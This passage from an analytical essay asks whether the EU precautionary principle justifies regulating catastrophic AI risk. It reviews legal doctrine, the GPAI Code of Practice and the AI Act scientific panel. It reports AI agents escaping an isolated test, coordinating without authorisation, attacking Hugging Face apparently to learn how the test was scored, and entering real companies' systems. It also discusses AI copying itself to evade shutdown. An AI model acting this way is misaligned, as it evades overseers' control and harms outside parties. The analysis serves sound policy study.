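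In *The Human Imperative*, the English edition of their book, Nemitz and Pfeffer (2023) respond to an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. They think a pause is sensible in principle but completely unrealistic, and complain that the letter draws too much attention to uncontrolled superintelligence. In their view, the problem of control includes both people losing control of the technology and a few companies controlling it without answering to anyone. They want strict, binding rules for AI, partly because of "existential risks to humanity". They therefore already use one rationale for both kinds of harm, but it would be more convincing with an account of how one kind could lead to the other.

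### Harms that add up

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh proposes such an account in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). She calls the usual picture "decisive" risk, in which an abrupt, large-scale event, typically caused by a superintelligent system with the wrong goals, ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. Under her alternative, "accumulative" risk, many less severe disruptions weaken society over a long time, until a shock it might once have survived causes a collapse from which it cannot recover.

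The disruptions Kasirzadeh lists are familiar social problems: unaccountable systems, unfair bias, misinformation, loss of privacy, malicious use, and political, economic or environmental instability. If she is right, a regulator who reduces bias and misinformation also reduces existential risk, and the two groups in the AI debate have less to disagree about.

Kasirzadeh compares these disruptions to greenhouse gas emissions, which each seem minor but together change the climate. Under *Vorsorge*, Germany dealt with this kind of problem by requiring filters on every large plant. By analogy, a regulator could limit each source of AI harm without proving that it would cause a catastrophe.

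Scientists can measure the carbon dioxide that accumulates in the atmosphere, but the harms from a biased hiring model and a faked video have no common unit, which weakens the comparison. Societies also repair some of the damage, as the Dutch state has tried to do by compensating parents. A scandal can even make a country more resilient if it leads to better rules. Kasirzadeh suggests that researchers could look for critical thresholds using risk assessments, past trends, expert opinion and regular monitoring, but does not say where the thresholds lie, and without a known threshold nobody can tell how close a society is to collapse.

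Orwat, Staab and Gazos, three technology assessors in Karlsruhe, are more cautious about the connection. Their 2026 conference abstract, *Does the focus on the existential risks of AI detract from attention to systemic risks?*, uses "systemic risk" in the sense common in risk research, for harm that arises from interactions across a whole system. They argue that the AI Act misses this because it treats systemic risks as something that individual providers or users cause. They say that several such dynamics are already visible, including feedback, dependence on dominant companies, and failures that cascade from one supplier to the next. The abstract gives no data on how common or serious these are.

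Orwat, Staab and Gazos think systemic risks to safety, security and the environment may be connected to existential risks. They consider it an open question whether the same is true of risks to fundamental rights and democracy. They still want researchers to study whether the gradual erosion of rights could be catastrophic, partly so that rights and democracy do not receive less attention than safety.

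There is good reason to separate the two groups. ITAS, the institute where they work, invited experts to study AI systems that interact. According to ITAS's *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, companies could switch off several malfunctioning chatbots without much harm, but similar interactions among autonomous agents in critical infrastructure might cause blackouts. A long winter blackout could kill people directly, whereas discrimination would have to pass through many more steps before it contributed to a catastrophe on that scale.

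### One chain, step by step

Suppose public agencies in many countries buy fraud-scoring tools built on the same general-purpose model, and the model is biased against foreign families.

| Step | Evidence | Main reason to act |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A tool singles out foreign families, and officials stop their payments. | Strong. A different kind of model did this in the Netherlands. | Prevention and rights law |
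| 2. The same fault appears in many agencies. | The mechanism is clear because one model can underlie many products. The likely extent is uncertain. | Precaution |
| 3. The fault lasts for years and affects the data used to train later models. | Partial. Dutch officials could not see what had produced a score. Whether the bias then grows depends on the system. | Precaution |
| 4. Many people stop trusting the state and withdraw from public services and politics. | Weak. Orwat and colleagues describe withdrawal from digital services as a possible effect and do not measure it. | Precaution, mainly research and monitoring |
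| 5. A pandemic or financial crisis comes, and the weakened governments cannot cope. | Crises do happen, but AI's contribution to such a failure is conjecture. | General crisis planning |
| 6. Society collapses and never recovers. | None for this chain. | None yet |

A chain cannot be more probable than its least probable step, so strong evidence for step 1 does little to support step 6. It would therefore be a mistake to cite the benefits scandal as evidence of existential risk. Kasirzadeh could answer that many chains would run at the same time and reinforce one another. This might raise the total risk substantially, but it would also make the risk harder to estimate, and each chain would still need evidence for its later steps.

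Precaution fits steps 2 to 4 best. At these steps, the way the harm could spread is identifiable, but nobody knows how far it will go, and waiting could make it harder to undo. An authority could require sellers to tell all their customers about a fault that any one customer finds. It could also give independent researchers access to the tools and limit how many essential services depend on a single model. It could relax these rules if the researchers found little spread and no loss of trust. An ethics council could recommend all these measures even though the EU case law on precaution does not cover discrimination.

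People who care mostly about discrimination and people who fear a collapse could both support these measures without agreeing about step 6. This is the best case for a shared rationale, because precaution adds something that prevention lacks and the harms along the way are serious enough to justify the measures. The rationale does not cover a sudden loss of control over a new model, which could happen without any of these steps. A country could stop its welfare offices from discriminating, keep its citizens' trust, and remain just as exposed to that danger. Kasirzadeh presents the accumulative and decisive routes as complementary, so evidence for the first does not establish the second.

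## Catastrophic risk and the bar on purely hypothetical risk

The third premise is that catastrophic risks fall under precaution. Nobody disputes that mass death or a permanent loss of control over AI would be serious enough, but critics question whether there is enough evidence. The EU courts do not let an authority act on a purely hypothetical risk, and these critics think the risk of an AI catastrophe is purely hypothetical.

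Philosophers have found good reasons for a bar of this kind that do not depend on EU law, even though it can seem safer to act on any possibility of unlimited damage, however weak the evidence.

### Why a bare possibility is not enough

In 2002 the philosopher Neil Manson criticised a version of precaution that he called the catastrophe principle. *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (Turner and Hartzell, 2004) explains that this principle requires precautions whenever, for all anyone knows, an activity might lead to catastrophe. Manson compared it to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because unbelief might bring eternal suffering. A well-known reply is that there might instead be a god who punishes people for believing only to be safe. If the mere possibility of eternal suffering is enough to make an option too dangerous, then both belief and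 unbelief are too dangerous.

The same thing happens if someone applies the catastrophe principle to AI:

1. For all anyone knows, building a more capable model might lead to human extinction, so the developer must not build it.
2. For all anyone knows, not building the model might also lead to extinction, because a plague might come that only this model could have stopped. So the developer must build it.
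3. The developer has to do one or the other, so the principle forbids everything it could do.

The first story may be far more credible than the second, but this makes no difference under the catastrophe principle, which requires only that a catastrophe be possible.

Hansson (2005), in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, studies "mere possibility arguments" in debates about nanotechnology. In such an argument, someone reasons that A can lead to B, that B would be bad, and that nobody should therefore do A. This reasoning can be sound. If a visitor to an arms factory picks up a new pistol and is about to fire it at his own head for fun, someone should tell him that it might be loaded, even if there is no reason to think so. The visitor loses nothing by putting the pistol down. The reasoning is much less convincing as a case for stopping research on tiny devices that carry drugs to a diseased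 organ. The devices might turn out to be toxic after many years, but they might also cure people whom present treatments cannot.

The bigger problem is that people can invent any number of these arguments. Almost any action could cause a social conflict that ends in war, and so could doing nothing. Hansson therefore proposes two tests to find the possibilities that deserve attention.

An argument against an action fails the test of alternative effects if the action could just as plausibly have an opposite effect that matters at least as much. Robots the size of insects could carry out military attacks, but they could also gather intelligence that makes war less likely. The argument that they could carry out attacks therefore fails unless someone can give a reason to think one effect more plausible. An argument fails the test of alternative causes if the bad outcome is just as plausible without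 the action. Critics of nanotechnology warned that it would widen the gap between rich and poor countries, but almost any useful invention might do that, so this is a poor argument against nanotechnology in particular.

An irreversible loss of control over AI easily passes the second test, since it cannot happen without AI. A deliberately started epidemic is less clear, because people could start one without AI, so passing depends on whether AI makes one more plausible. The first test is harder for both, because supporters of AI can always reply that a better model might prevent some other disaster. To rebut this, a critic needs evidence that the danger is more credible than the prospect of AI preventing that other disaster.

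A later article, *Coping with the unpredictable effects of future technologies* (Hansson, 2011), made the tests part of a longer procedure. People first look for possibilities that point in different directions, and scientists then make some of them more specific or refute them. After the two tests, people judge how serious the remaining possibilities are by asking whether the effects are new, whether they are limited in space and time, and whether they interfere with complex systems. The last step is to look for a decision that people could still defend in hindsight. Permanent loss of control would rank as very serious, but scientists have to examine that possibility first.

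### Plausibility and probability

One of two common ways to exclude far-fetched dangers is the *de minimis* rule, under which a regulator ignores any risk below a set probability, such as one in a million per year.

The other is a plausibility threshold, which concerns the reasons for thinking the harm could happen. The regulator asks how the harm would come about, whether anyone has observed some of the steps, and what competent critics have found wrong with the account. It can answer these questions without assigning the harm a probability.

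A *de minimis* threshold does not work for AI catastrophes, although many people have estimated their probability. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026), a review of academic papers on existential risk from AI, found that such calculations are very widespread. One paper estimated that building on language models could reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI to about 0.05%. Even this fairly optimistic estimate would exceed the regulator's threshold of one in a million by a factor of 500.

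But a probability cut-off helps only if the estimate has a sound basis, and anyone can state a number without one. The woman who went to court over the particle accelerator at CERN could have claimed a 1% chance that black holes would swallow the Earth, and a sceptic about AI could claim that the chance of catastrophe is one in a billion. To judge the basis for such estimates, the regulator has to assess plausibility again.

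Hopster (2021) argues in *Climate Uncertainty, Real Possibilities and the Precautionary Principle* that probabilities in such cases are unclear rather than absent. Anyone who can tell a real possibility from a fantasy must have some evidence, and could in principle express it as a rough range of probabilities. But the range may be too wide to use, or may come from a method that nobody trusts.

This leads to a puzzle that the philosophers J. Adam Carter and Martin Peterson raised in 2015. Suppose a climate model gives an 18% chance that an ice sheet will start to collapse by 2050, and experts are 50% confident in the model. Multiplying the two gives 9%. If their confidence falls to 10%, the result is 1.8%. So there seems to be less reason for precaution when the science is worse, which appears to be the opposite of what a precautionary principle should imply.

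Hopster replies that the multiplication is right as long as the outcome stays fixed. If two metres is the worst realistic rise in the North Sea, weaker evidence for that rise makes it less credible. But if scientists have forecast a rise of at most one metre on weak evidence, the true worst case may be higher, and people should prepare for more.

Doubts about AI research can therefore weaken or strengthen the case for precaution. Flaws in a laboratory experiment weaken it if that experiment is the main evidence that models resist shutdown, but flaws in a safety test that found no problems strengthen it if that test is the main reason for confidence.

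Hopster, like the German courts, accepts that worse potential catastrophes require less evidence to justify precaution, but only if the threat has passed a minimum threshold of plausibility. For example, opponents of 5G phone networks fear enormous damage to health, but no credible science supports this fear, so the size of the feared damage does not strengthen the case for precaution.

A threshold can also be too high. Turner and Hartzell point out that if regulators demand strong evidence before they recognise a threat, the precautionary principle stops working in the uncertain cases it was designed for. The *Pfizer* rule avoids both extremes by requiring adequate scientific support but not proof.

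### The case that AI catastrophe passes

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law already obliges states to regulate AI because AI might cause human extinction. They apply the precautionary principle as part of international law, so their argument does not rely on the EU treaties.

Druzin and colleagues' first premise is that scientists disagree about whether AI poses an existential threat at all. For some other activities, everyone accepts that there is a risk, and for others, scientists accept that harm is possible but do not know how likely it is. They cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. They say the same respondents put the odds of an existential catastrophe at 10% or more, but that figure seems to come from a second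 survey cited in their footnote. Either way, this is evidence of what researchers believed in 2022, before the current models existed.

The second premise is that the damage could be irreversible. The article separates two problems that people often confuse: the control problem, which is how to stay in charge of a system more intelligent than its makers, and the alignment problem, which is how to give it goals that match what people want. If people solve only the control problem, they can correct a system that misbehaves, but if they solve only the alignment problem, they have no control over a system that happens to treat them well. If they solve neither, they may never get a second chance. Druzin and colleagues compare this to the position of small island states in the climate negotiations. In 1991 Vanuatu's ambassador said "The proof, we fear, will kill us" to explain why those states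 could not wait for conclusive proof.

Third, they hold that precaution is a general principle of international law and covers more than the environment. They can point to treaties on chemicals and biotechnology and to trade rules on food safety. But their own footnotes show that this premise is contested. A World Trade Organization panel noted in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general principle, and at least one specialist argues that in general international law it still applies only to the environment.

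The fourth premise is that the principle requires action rather than merely permitting it. In 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that states sponsoring deep seabed mining must take precautions if the evidence is insufficient but there are "plausible indications of potential risks". Druzin and colleagues want to go further and make AI developers prove that their products are safe. They concede that this reading does not yet have enough international support, and the International Court of Justice declined to shift the burden of proof in a 2010 dispute over pulp mills.

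The last premise brings in the right to life. Human rights treaties forbid states from killing people arbitrarily and require them to protect people from others. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors one of the main treaties, wrote in 2019 that the duty to protect covers reasonably foreseeable threats, even if nobody has died. The European Court of Human Rights has required states to control dangerous activities, such as running a waste site or reservoir near people's homes. The treaties do not bind AI companies directly, but a state could fulfil its duty by licensing and supervising them.

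Some case law is less helpful to the argument. When the police fail to protect a particular person, the European Court asks whether they knew, or should have known, of a "real and immediate" risk to that person's life. Druzin and colleagues think this test is too narrow for threats to society as a whole. They prefer the committee's 2022 decision in *Daniel Billy v. Australia*, which considered the danger that rising seas would pose to islanders in 10 to 15 years. But the committee found no violation of the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to act. A government could also claim that it still has time to act on AI, though this would be less convincing if that time might be short and nobody knew when it would end.

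The argument is a strong reply to a government that uses scientific disagreement as an excuse for doing nothing, but it is weaker on whether the threat is plausible enough. The article concludes that the threat meets the threshold because many leading experts are increasingly worried. Their worry is a good reason to commission a scientific assessment, but under *Pfizer* it cannot replace one. The seabed ruling and the human rights cases do not help establish plausibility, because they apply only to risks that are already plausible or foreseeable.

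### The case that it fails

Bareis and two colleagues, all affiliated with the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, a centre of German technology assessment, examined the quality of academic arguments about AI and existential or catastrophic risk. On 27 September 2024 they searched the academic databases Scopus and Web of Science, which returned 233 results, or 188 without duplicates. They kept 110 after reading the abstracts and 81 after a closer reading. At least two of the three reviewers read each of the 81 papers. They recorded how each paper defined AI and risk, how it handled time and probability, and which social and material conditions it considered.

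Bareis and colleagues criticize many papers for treating AI as a rival to humans and taking success in games and benchmarks as a sign of general ability. A considerable share linked loss of control to consciousness, sentience or similar mental states, often without showing how a machine could acquire them. Papers tended to shift from existing AI to artificial general intelligence, which they defined badly or not at all. Bareis and colleagues also think the many calculations of dates and probabilities make speculation seem precise and their writers look like experts on the future.

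Most strikingly, almost none of the papers discussed the chips, data, money and political conditions that AI development depends on. They described AI as an independent agent whose abilities keep growing. The few exceptions included a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, who argued that physical limits and declining research productivity make runaway growth unlikely.

Bareis and colleagues conclude that these futures are closer to "wishful worries" than to plausible developments that policymakers must prioritize. They advise people to pay less attention to the worst imaginable outcome and more to how AI is built, owned and used now. They also suggest that readers of such papers ask whether the argument rests on benchmarks, whether it mentions infrastructure and regulation, and whether the writer has a financial or political interest in drawing attention to AI.

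These are good questions, and the criticism of invented probabilities is convincing. But the review assesses arguments and does not test any AI systems, and a conclusion can be true even if eighty-one papers argue for it badly. The search also missed much of the relevant evidence, because developers and testing institutes often publish their results in reports that academic databases do not index. Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that they did not cover every publication or, apparently, every scientific view.

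The complaint about consciousness also does not apply to the better versions of the argument. Druzin and colleagues write that sentience has nothing to do with how dangerous a system is, and compare AI to a runaway train. On their account, a system is dangerous if it has a goal and can pursue it in ways that people cannot stop.

### "If and then"

Bareis and colleagues draw on the philosopher of science Alfred Nordmann, who criticised a habit he saw in debates about nanotechnology and human enhancement. In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) describes sentences that begin with a technology that might be possible and end with a consequence that supposedly needs attention now, as if the technology were no longer hypothetical. For example, if people could stop ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounts to murder. This turns into the claim that anyone who doubts such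 research today is complicit in murder.

A similar sentence about AI would be: "If a machine becomes far more intelligent than people, it will be impossible to switch off, so governments must prepare for a machine that they cannot switch off." The second half may follow from the first, but the sentence gives no reason to believe the first.

Nordmann thinks this does practical damage because ethical concern is scarce. An ethics council that spends a year on immortality has less time for technologies already in use. He also complains that people confuse what the laws of nature allow with what engineers can build.

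The argument from scarcity is reasonable, but it does not show that councils should consider only present problems. How much attention a danger deserves depends on its size as well as its likelihood. Some rules also take years to prepare, and if a council waits until a technology has arrived, its advice may come too late to influence the design.

Nordmann accepts some warnings about the future. In a footnote, he accepts the statement that the Netherlands will be under water within a few decades if current warming trends continue. His reason is that it led people to ask whether the trends would continue and what could stop them, and they could investigate both questions in the present. His criticism therefore allows for a warning about AI that starts from what existing systems do. There was little to investigate in such systems in 2007, but a good deal more by the end of 2026.

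### What happened after the search

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio and colleagues, came out in February 2026 and gave some support to both sides. It found that criminals and state-linked hackers were already using AI. It also reported that several companies had added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. It judged that the AI systems of the time could not cause a loss of control, though they were improving in relevant ways.

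In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, an outside platform for sharing AI models. They were supposed to be taking a cybersecurity test in isolation from one another. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

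On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that two OpenAI models had taken over its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The models' safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a mistake in the set-up gave them extra access at the start. The result therefore does not prove that they would defeat an alert security team. But an earlier OpenAI model had never succeeded on this network, so the ability had grown quickly.

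This evidence weakens the case that the threat is mere speculation, because existing systems have already done part of what the critics called science fiction. The agents at Hugging Face coordinated an attack that nobody had ordered, and they did not have to be conscious or superintelligent to do it.

The evidence also supports some of what Bareis and colleagues recommend. A company decided how to run the test and how to isolate the agents, and the isolation failed. Preventing a repeat requires studying those decisions, and therefore how people build and use AI now. The evidence supports Druzin and colleagues less than it might seem to, because they argue from the risk of extinction, and neither the break-in nor the network tests came anywhere near that.

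### Four catastrophes, tested separately

"AI catastrophe" covers several events, and evidence for one does not necessarily support another. The table applies the European Commission's three conditions and the *Pfizer* rule to four catastrophes. All four would harm health or safety, so they fall within the precautionary principle's scope.

| Catastrophe | Harmful effect | Scientific evaluation | Remaining uncertainty | Purely hypothetical? |
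|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack on essential services | Hospitals or power grids fail for a long time | Extensive tests, and a real break-in | Whether an attack could defeat active defenders and kill many people | No |
| Biological misuse | Someone deliberately starts an epidemic | Tests of how much models help novices | Whether the help is enough to succeed in practice | No |
| Irreversible loss of control | People can never correct or stop a harmful system | Tests of separate abilities, and one temporary failure | Whether a system could resist correction permanently | Probably not |
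| Extinction | Everyone dies | Expert opinion and theoretical argument | Almost every step from loss of control to the death of everyone | Probably, if it is the only ground for acting |

The case is clearest for cyberattacks. Some of the risk is well enough understood for ordinary prevention, since hackers already use AI and software companies know how to repair flaws. Precaution is needed for the risk that breaking into a network leads to mass casualties. An authority can require developers to test their models and restrict access to the most dangerous ones without waiting for a hospital system to collapse.

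Biological misuse resembles the antibiotic dispute in *Pfizer* quite closely, because there is evidence of a danger but not of its size. Developers cannot rule out that their models would meaningfully help a novice, but nobody knows how often such help would lead to a successful attack. Failing to rule out a danger is weak evidence for it by itself, as the CERN case showed, but it counts for more here because the developers were testing for a specific kind of help and because people have made biological weapons without AI.

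*Pfizer* requires scientific advice to be transparent, but publishing the details of these tests could help the people the authority wants to stop. The authority could let independent experts examine the results in confidence and publish only their conclusions. A court might accept this, but none has yet had to decide.

Loss of control is the hardest case. If it includes temporary failures, as it does in the EU's Code of Practice, the break-in at Hugging Face is arguably an example, and the risk is no longer hypothetical. But a catastrophic loss of control is one that people cannot reverse, and people regained control after the break-in. Uuk and colleagues rated loss of control only "weakly plausible", partly because laboratory results might not carry over to real use. The break-in partly resolves that doubt, since the agents left their test and attacked a real company.

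The comparison with *Pfizer* works less well for permanence. Researchers had observed lasting resistance to antibiotics, but nobody has observed an AI system that people were permanently unable to stop. There are reasons to think this could happen, for example if a system copied itself to computers its developers could not find, but there is little evidence that current systems could keep evading a determined effort to stop them.

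The risk probably passes the bar on purely hypothetical risk. The authority would have evidence of agents that coordinate without permission, escape their restrictions and attack networks, and an understandable account of how more capable systems could make the failure permanent. *Pfizer* does not require evidence for every step in this account. However, a judge who considered permanence the essential part of the risk could reasonably disagree.

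To cause extinction, a system would also have to escape control permanently and then kill everyone, including people in remote places who hardly depend on technology. Druzin and colleagues describe how this might happen if people stood in the way of a system's goal, but they present no data on whether a system could do it. The risk of extinction is therefore much closer to the conjecture that *Pfizer* excludes.

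The threshold does not require data from an actual human extinction. This answers a defender who might object that the threshold is unfair because nobody will ever collect such data. Scientists studied nuclear winter without a nuclear war by modelling how smoke from burning cities would cool the climate and reduce harvests. Researchers could study the steps to extinction by AI in a similar way, and their results might change whether the risk meets the threshold.

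For most policies, this failure makes little difference. The risk of cyberattacks, biological misuse or loss of control can justify tests before release, secure computers and reliable ways to shut a model down, all of which would also reduce the risk of extinction. The failure matters for a measure so drastic that only the risk of extinction could justify it, such as a permanent worldwide ban on more capable models. The third premise is therefore true of some AI catastrophes, but it does not yet support such a measure.

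## What European bodies have said about AI and precaution

Premise 1 is the factual claim that European advisory bodies accept precaution as a norm for AI. Counting how often they use the word would be a poor test, because a writer can name the precautionary principle and draw no consequence from it, or argue for early action on weak evidence without naming it. The table below therefore also records the main reason each text gives for acting.

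Seven texts and bodies bear most directly on AI and precaution. The European Parliament passed a resolution on robots in 2017, and a group of experts appointed by the European Commission published policy recommendations on AI in 2019. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues drafted the safety and security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Technology assessors produced two shorter texts: the Austrian Parliament's *Existenzielle Risiken von Künstlicher Intelligenz* (2018), a two-page briefing on existential risks, and ITAS's *Uncontrollable artificial intelligence*, the outline of a research project in Karlsruhe. The AI Act's scientific panel has worked since June 2026, and the European Commission reports on its meetings. On 16 November 2026, two of the Commission's advisory groups, one of scientists and one of ethicists, published a joint statement, *The next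 phase of artificial intelligence* (Ethics Advice Mechanism).

| Text or body | Documented harms | Catastrophe | Names precaution? | Main reason for acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Parliament, 2017 | Raises discrimination and privacy | Notes that AI might one day surpass human intellect | Yes, as a duty of robotics researchers | Safety, dignity and autonomy |
| Austrian Parliament, 2018, updated 2022 | None | Loss of political control over AI | No | Future AI is unpredictable |
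| Commission's expert group, 2019 | Harm to individuals and society | Serious threats to society | Yes, as a rule for regulators | Proportionality and precaution |
| ITAS project, 2024–2025 | Mentions effects of generative AI on society | Uncontrollable AI | No | Public acceptance and economic success |
| Samwald and colleagues, 2025 | Rights, if the risk is specific to the most capable models | Weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks | Yes, for identifying risks | Keeping risks acceptable |
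| Scientific panel, 2026, as reported by the European Commission | Manipulation and socio-technical risks | Weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks | No | Enforcing the AI Act |
| Ethics Advice Mechanism, 2026 | Individual risks and fundamental rights | Highly autonomous or hard-to-reverse uses | Not in the abstract | Safety, rights and human agency |

Three of the seven name the principle, and none of the other four appears to reject it. The 2019 expert group went furthest. It wanted regulators to take precautionary measures when the evidence of a serious threat is uncertain and the stakes are high, and its examples included threats to the democratic process. This takes the principle well beyond the environment and health. The Parliament and the Code gave it a smaller role.

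Premise 1 is therefore true in a mild form. Some European bodies have accepted that uncertainty about AI does not excuse inaction, but the record does not show general agreement on a version of the precautionary principle specific enough for an authority to know what to do.

The precautionary principle's absence from the Austrian briefing is significant, because a writer who wants early action against an uncertain catastrophe has every reason to cite it, but its absence from a web page about a committee meeting means very little. Some advisers may think the principle too obvious to mention, but in that case their argument does not depend on it.

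### What precaution does in the Code of Practice

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to enforce them since August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A company can show that it meets these duties by following the Code of Practice or in some other way. The Code's safety chapter concerns only models with systemic risk, as the Act defines it.

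In recital (g), the companies that sign the Code recognise the important role of the precautionary principle, particularly where "the lack or quality of scientific data does not yet permit a complete assessment". The drafters infer from this that companies should take into account where current trends in adoption and research are heading when they identify systemic risks.

Suppose the number of people who talk to a company's chatbot for several hours a day is small but doubles every year, and psychologists cannot yet say whether such heavy use is harmful. Under recital (g), when the company assesses whether its model poses a systemic risk to public mental health, it should consider how many such users there will be in two or three years as well as how many there are today.

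This is a sensible use of precaution, but a narrow one, because the inference applies only to identifying risks. It also adds least for the four risks with the highest stakes, which every signatory must treat as identified whatever the trends show: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For these, extrapolation can still help a company imagine how the damage might happen. Recital (g) makes more difference to the remaining risks, such as those to mental health, the environment or fundamental rights, where the company has to decide whether a systemic risk exists.

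Other parts of the chapter are more precautionary than the recital that names the principle. For each of the four listed risks, a company must define measurable capability levels, including at least one that its model has not reached, and explain which safeguards each level would require. It must also estimate when one of its models will pass the highest level reached so far, and add a safety margin when judging whether a risk is acceptable.

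Suppose a company has decided to add strict safeguards to any model that can complete half of a set of biology tasks, and its new model completes 45%. The company allows a margin in case the testers failed to draw out everything the model can do, someone later connects it to better tools, or users find a way around its safeguards. If that margin is ten percentage points, the company must treat the model as though it had already passed the limit. The margin works like a toxicologist's safety factor, although toxicologists have much more experience to base the number on.

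The chapter also allows a company to continue developing, selling or using a model only if it has found the systemic risks acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or soon will be, the company must act before it continues, for example by restricting access, adding safeguards, withdrawing the model or not releasing it. It must then assess the risks again.

A third precautionary element is the required quality of safeguards. Companies will often have to use methods that are at least state of the art unless they can "conclusively" rule out a systemic risk with something less advanced. The Code defines state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology, which goes beyond best practice. This requirement closely resembles the smelter operator's duty under *Vorsorge* to install the modern filter, and it has the same weakness when applied to AI.

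### Proportionate to what?

Recital (c) requires companies to keep their assessments and safeguards in proportion to the systemic risks. The European Commission's guidelines of 2000 also combined proportionality with precaution. But recitals (c) and (g) are hard to apply together, because recital (g) is meant for risks whose size is unknown, and a company cannot easily keep its effort in proportion to such a risk.

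Samwald and colleagues deal with this partly by accepting rough estimates. A company has to estimate the probability and severity of each harm, but it may use a rating such as "moderate" or "critical", or a grid that combines "unlikely" with "high impact", so it doesn't have to invent a percentage. This also makes it easy to choose a convenient rating, because two honest teams could rate the same model differently and nobody could show that either was wrong.

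Lawyers who interpret the Code may consider proportionality before precaution. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses the commitment on who inside a company answers for systemic risk. Its abstract gives special weight to two general principles of EU law, proportionality and *effet utile* (the rule that judges should read a law so that it achieves its purpose). It does not mention precaution. This is only weak evidence that lawyers will put proportionality first, since assigning responsibility within a company raises few questions about scientific uncertainty.

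### Rights in the appendices

On paper, the Code covers harms like those in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. Its first appendix lists five types of risk: to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The examples include discrimination, loss of privacy, damage to democratic processes and concentration of power. The Code also lists a model's tendency towards discriminatory bias as a possible source of systemic risk, alongside power-seeking and collusion with other models.

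But a risk outside the four that every company must address counts as systemic only if it is specific to the most capable models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. Discrimination may fail the first condition. The Dutch tax authority's model discriminated even though it was simple by today's standards, so a developer could argue that bias does not depend on high capability. That argument would be less convincing for a model so capable that thousands of public offices relied on it for decisions about people's lives.

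A company also has more freedom over risks to rights. It must define measurable levels of capability for the four compulsory risks, but it may choose different criteria for others if such levels would not be suitable. This is reasonable because violations of rights have no safe threshold. Even so, the company must set measurable limits for the catastrophic risks but can use any criteria it can justify for most risks to rights.

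The Code covers both kinds of harm in one procedure but does not treat them equally. The Dutch model would fall outside the safety chapter because it did only one job. A tax office buying a similar model today would have to consult the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, data protection law and anti-discrimination law.

### What the Code does not require

Under the strict version of precaution in the Wingspread Statement, a developer would have to show that its model is safe, consider not building it, and give the public a say. A company that signs the Code has to send the Commission's AI Office a report justifying its decision to proceed, but it does not have to prove that there is no appreciable risk. The company chooses its own criteria for acceptable risk, makes its own assessment and decides whether to go ahead. It does not have to hold a public consultation, although the methods it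 may use to gather information include interviews and surveys of the public.

The Code provides some outside checks. Companies must give independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models, except models similar to one already found safe. This access must include the versions with the fewest safeguards, where they exist. Companies may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the agreed rules and publish unwelcome results. The AI Office receives the company's full safety plan, but the company does not need the Office's approval to release a model. The stop rule is therefore only as strict as the limits the company has set, unless the Commission uses its own powers under the Act.

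The Code is decent evidence for premise 1, because independent experts wrote precaution into a text for the companies that build the most capable models, even though the Act does not name the principle and nobody had to include it. It is poor evidence for a more demanding version of the premise, because the duty the experts drew from precaution is to look ahead when listing risks.

### The scientific panel in 2026

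The European Commission appointed the 60 members of the scientific panel on 1 June 2026, according to its announcement *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). They serve for two years in a personal capacity, and most work at universities. Their nominee for chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, helped set up Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Yoshua Bengio and Matthias Samwald, who both chaired working groups for the Code, are also members.

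The panel soon had incidents to consider. On 18 September, after the July break-in at Hugging Face, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test. The model had guessed login details that it treated as part of the exercise. Anthropic reported similar incidents. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reported that EU officials maintained their rules already gave regulators the tools to respond, but that legal experts doubted how far those powers extend.

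On 9 October the panel held a special meeting on these incidents. It also discussed recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors, and whether people can still monitor what advanced models are doing. Members then contributed questions to the AI Office's formal requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic. The Office asked about every case in which a model had broken out of containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed since. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* describes this work and the meeting in Brussels on 23 November, where members planned their first studies. These will cover testing methods, cyber risk, manipulation and socio-technical risks, weapons, and loss of control.

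The Commission's accounts do not mention precaution or report that the panel has sent the AI Office a formal alert. The European Commission's *Article 90* allows the panel to send an alert if it only suspects a concrete risk, or only suspects that a model meets the conditions for classification as posing systemic risk. That is a fairly low standard of proof, and in that respect the article is precautionary. But a suspected risk has to be concrete, so a trend that points to danger from a future model would not be enough. The panel would have to address such a trend through its studies and advice.

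In its first six months, the panel mostly examined past events. Its members asked what went wrong, as investigators would after any serious accident, and didn't need to take a position on the precautionary principle to do so. Their answers might still supply some of the evidence that precaution needs. If the companies cannot explain how their models got out, or had to change their safeguards repeatedly, it will be harder to call an irreversible loss of control purely hypothetical.

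### The Parliament and its fear of AI

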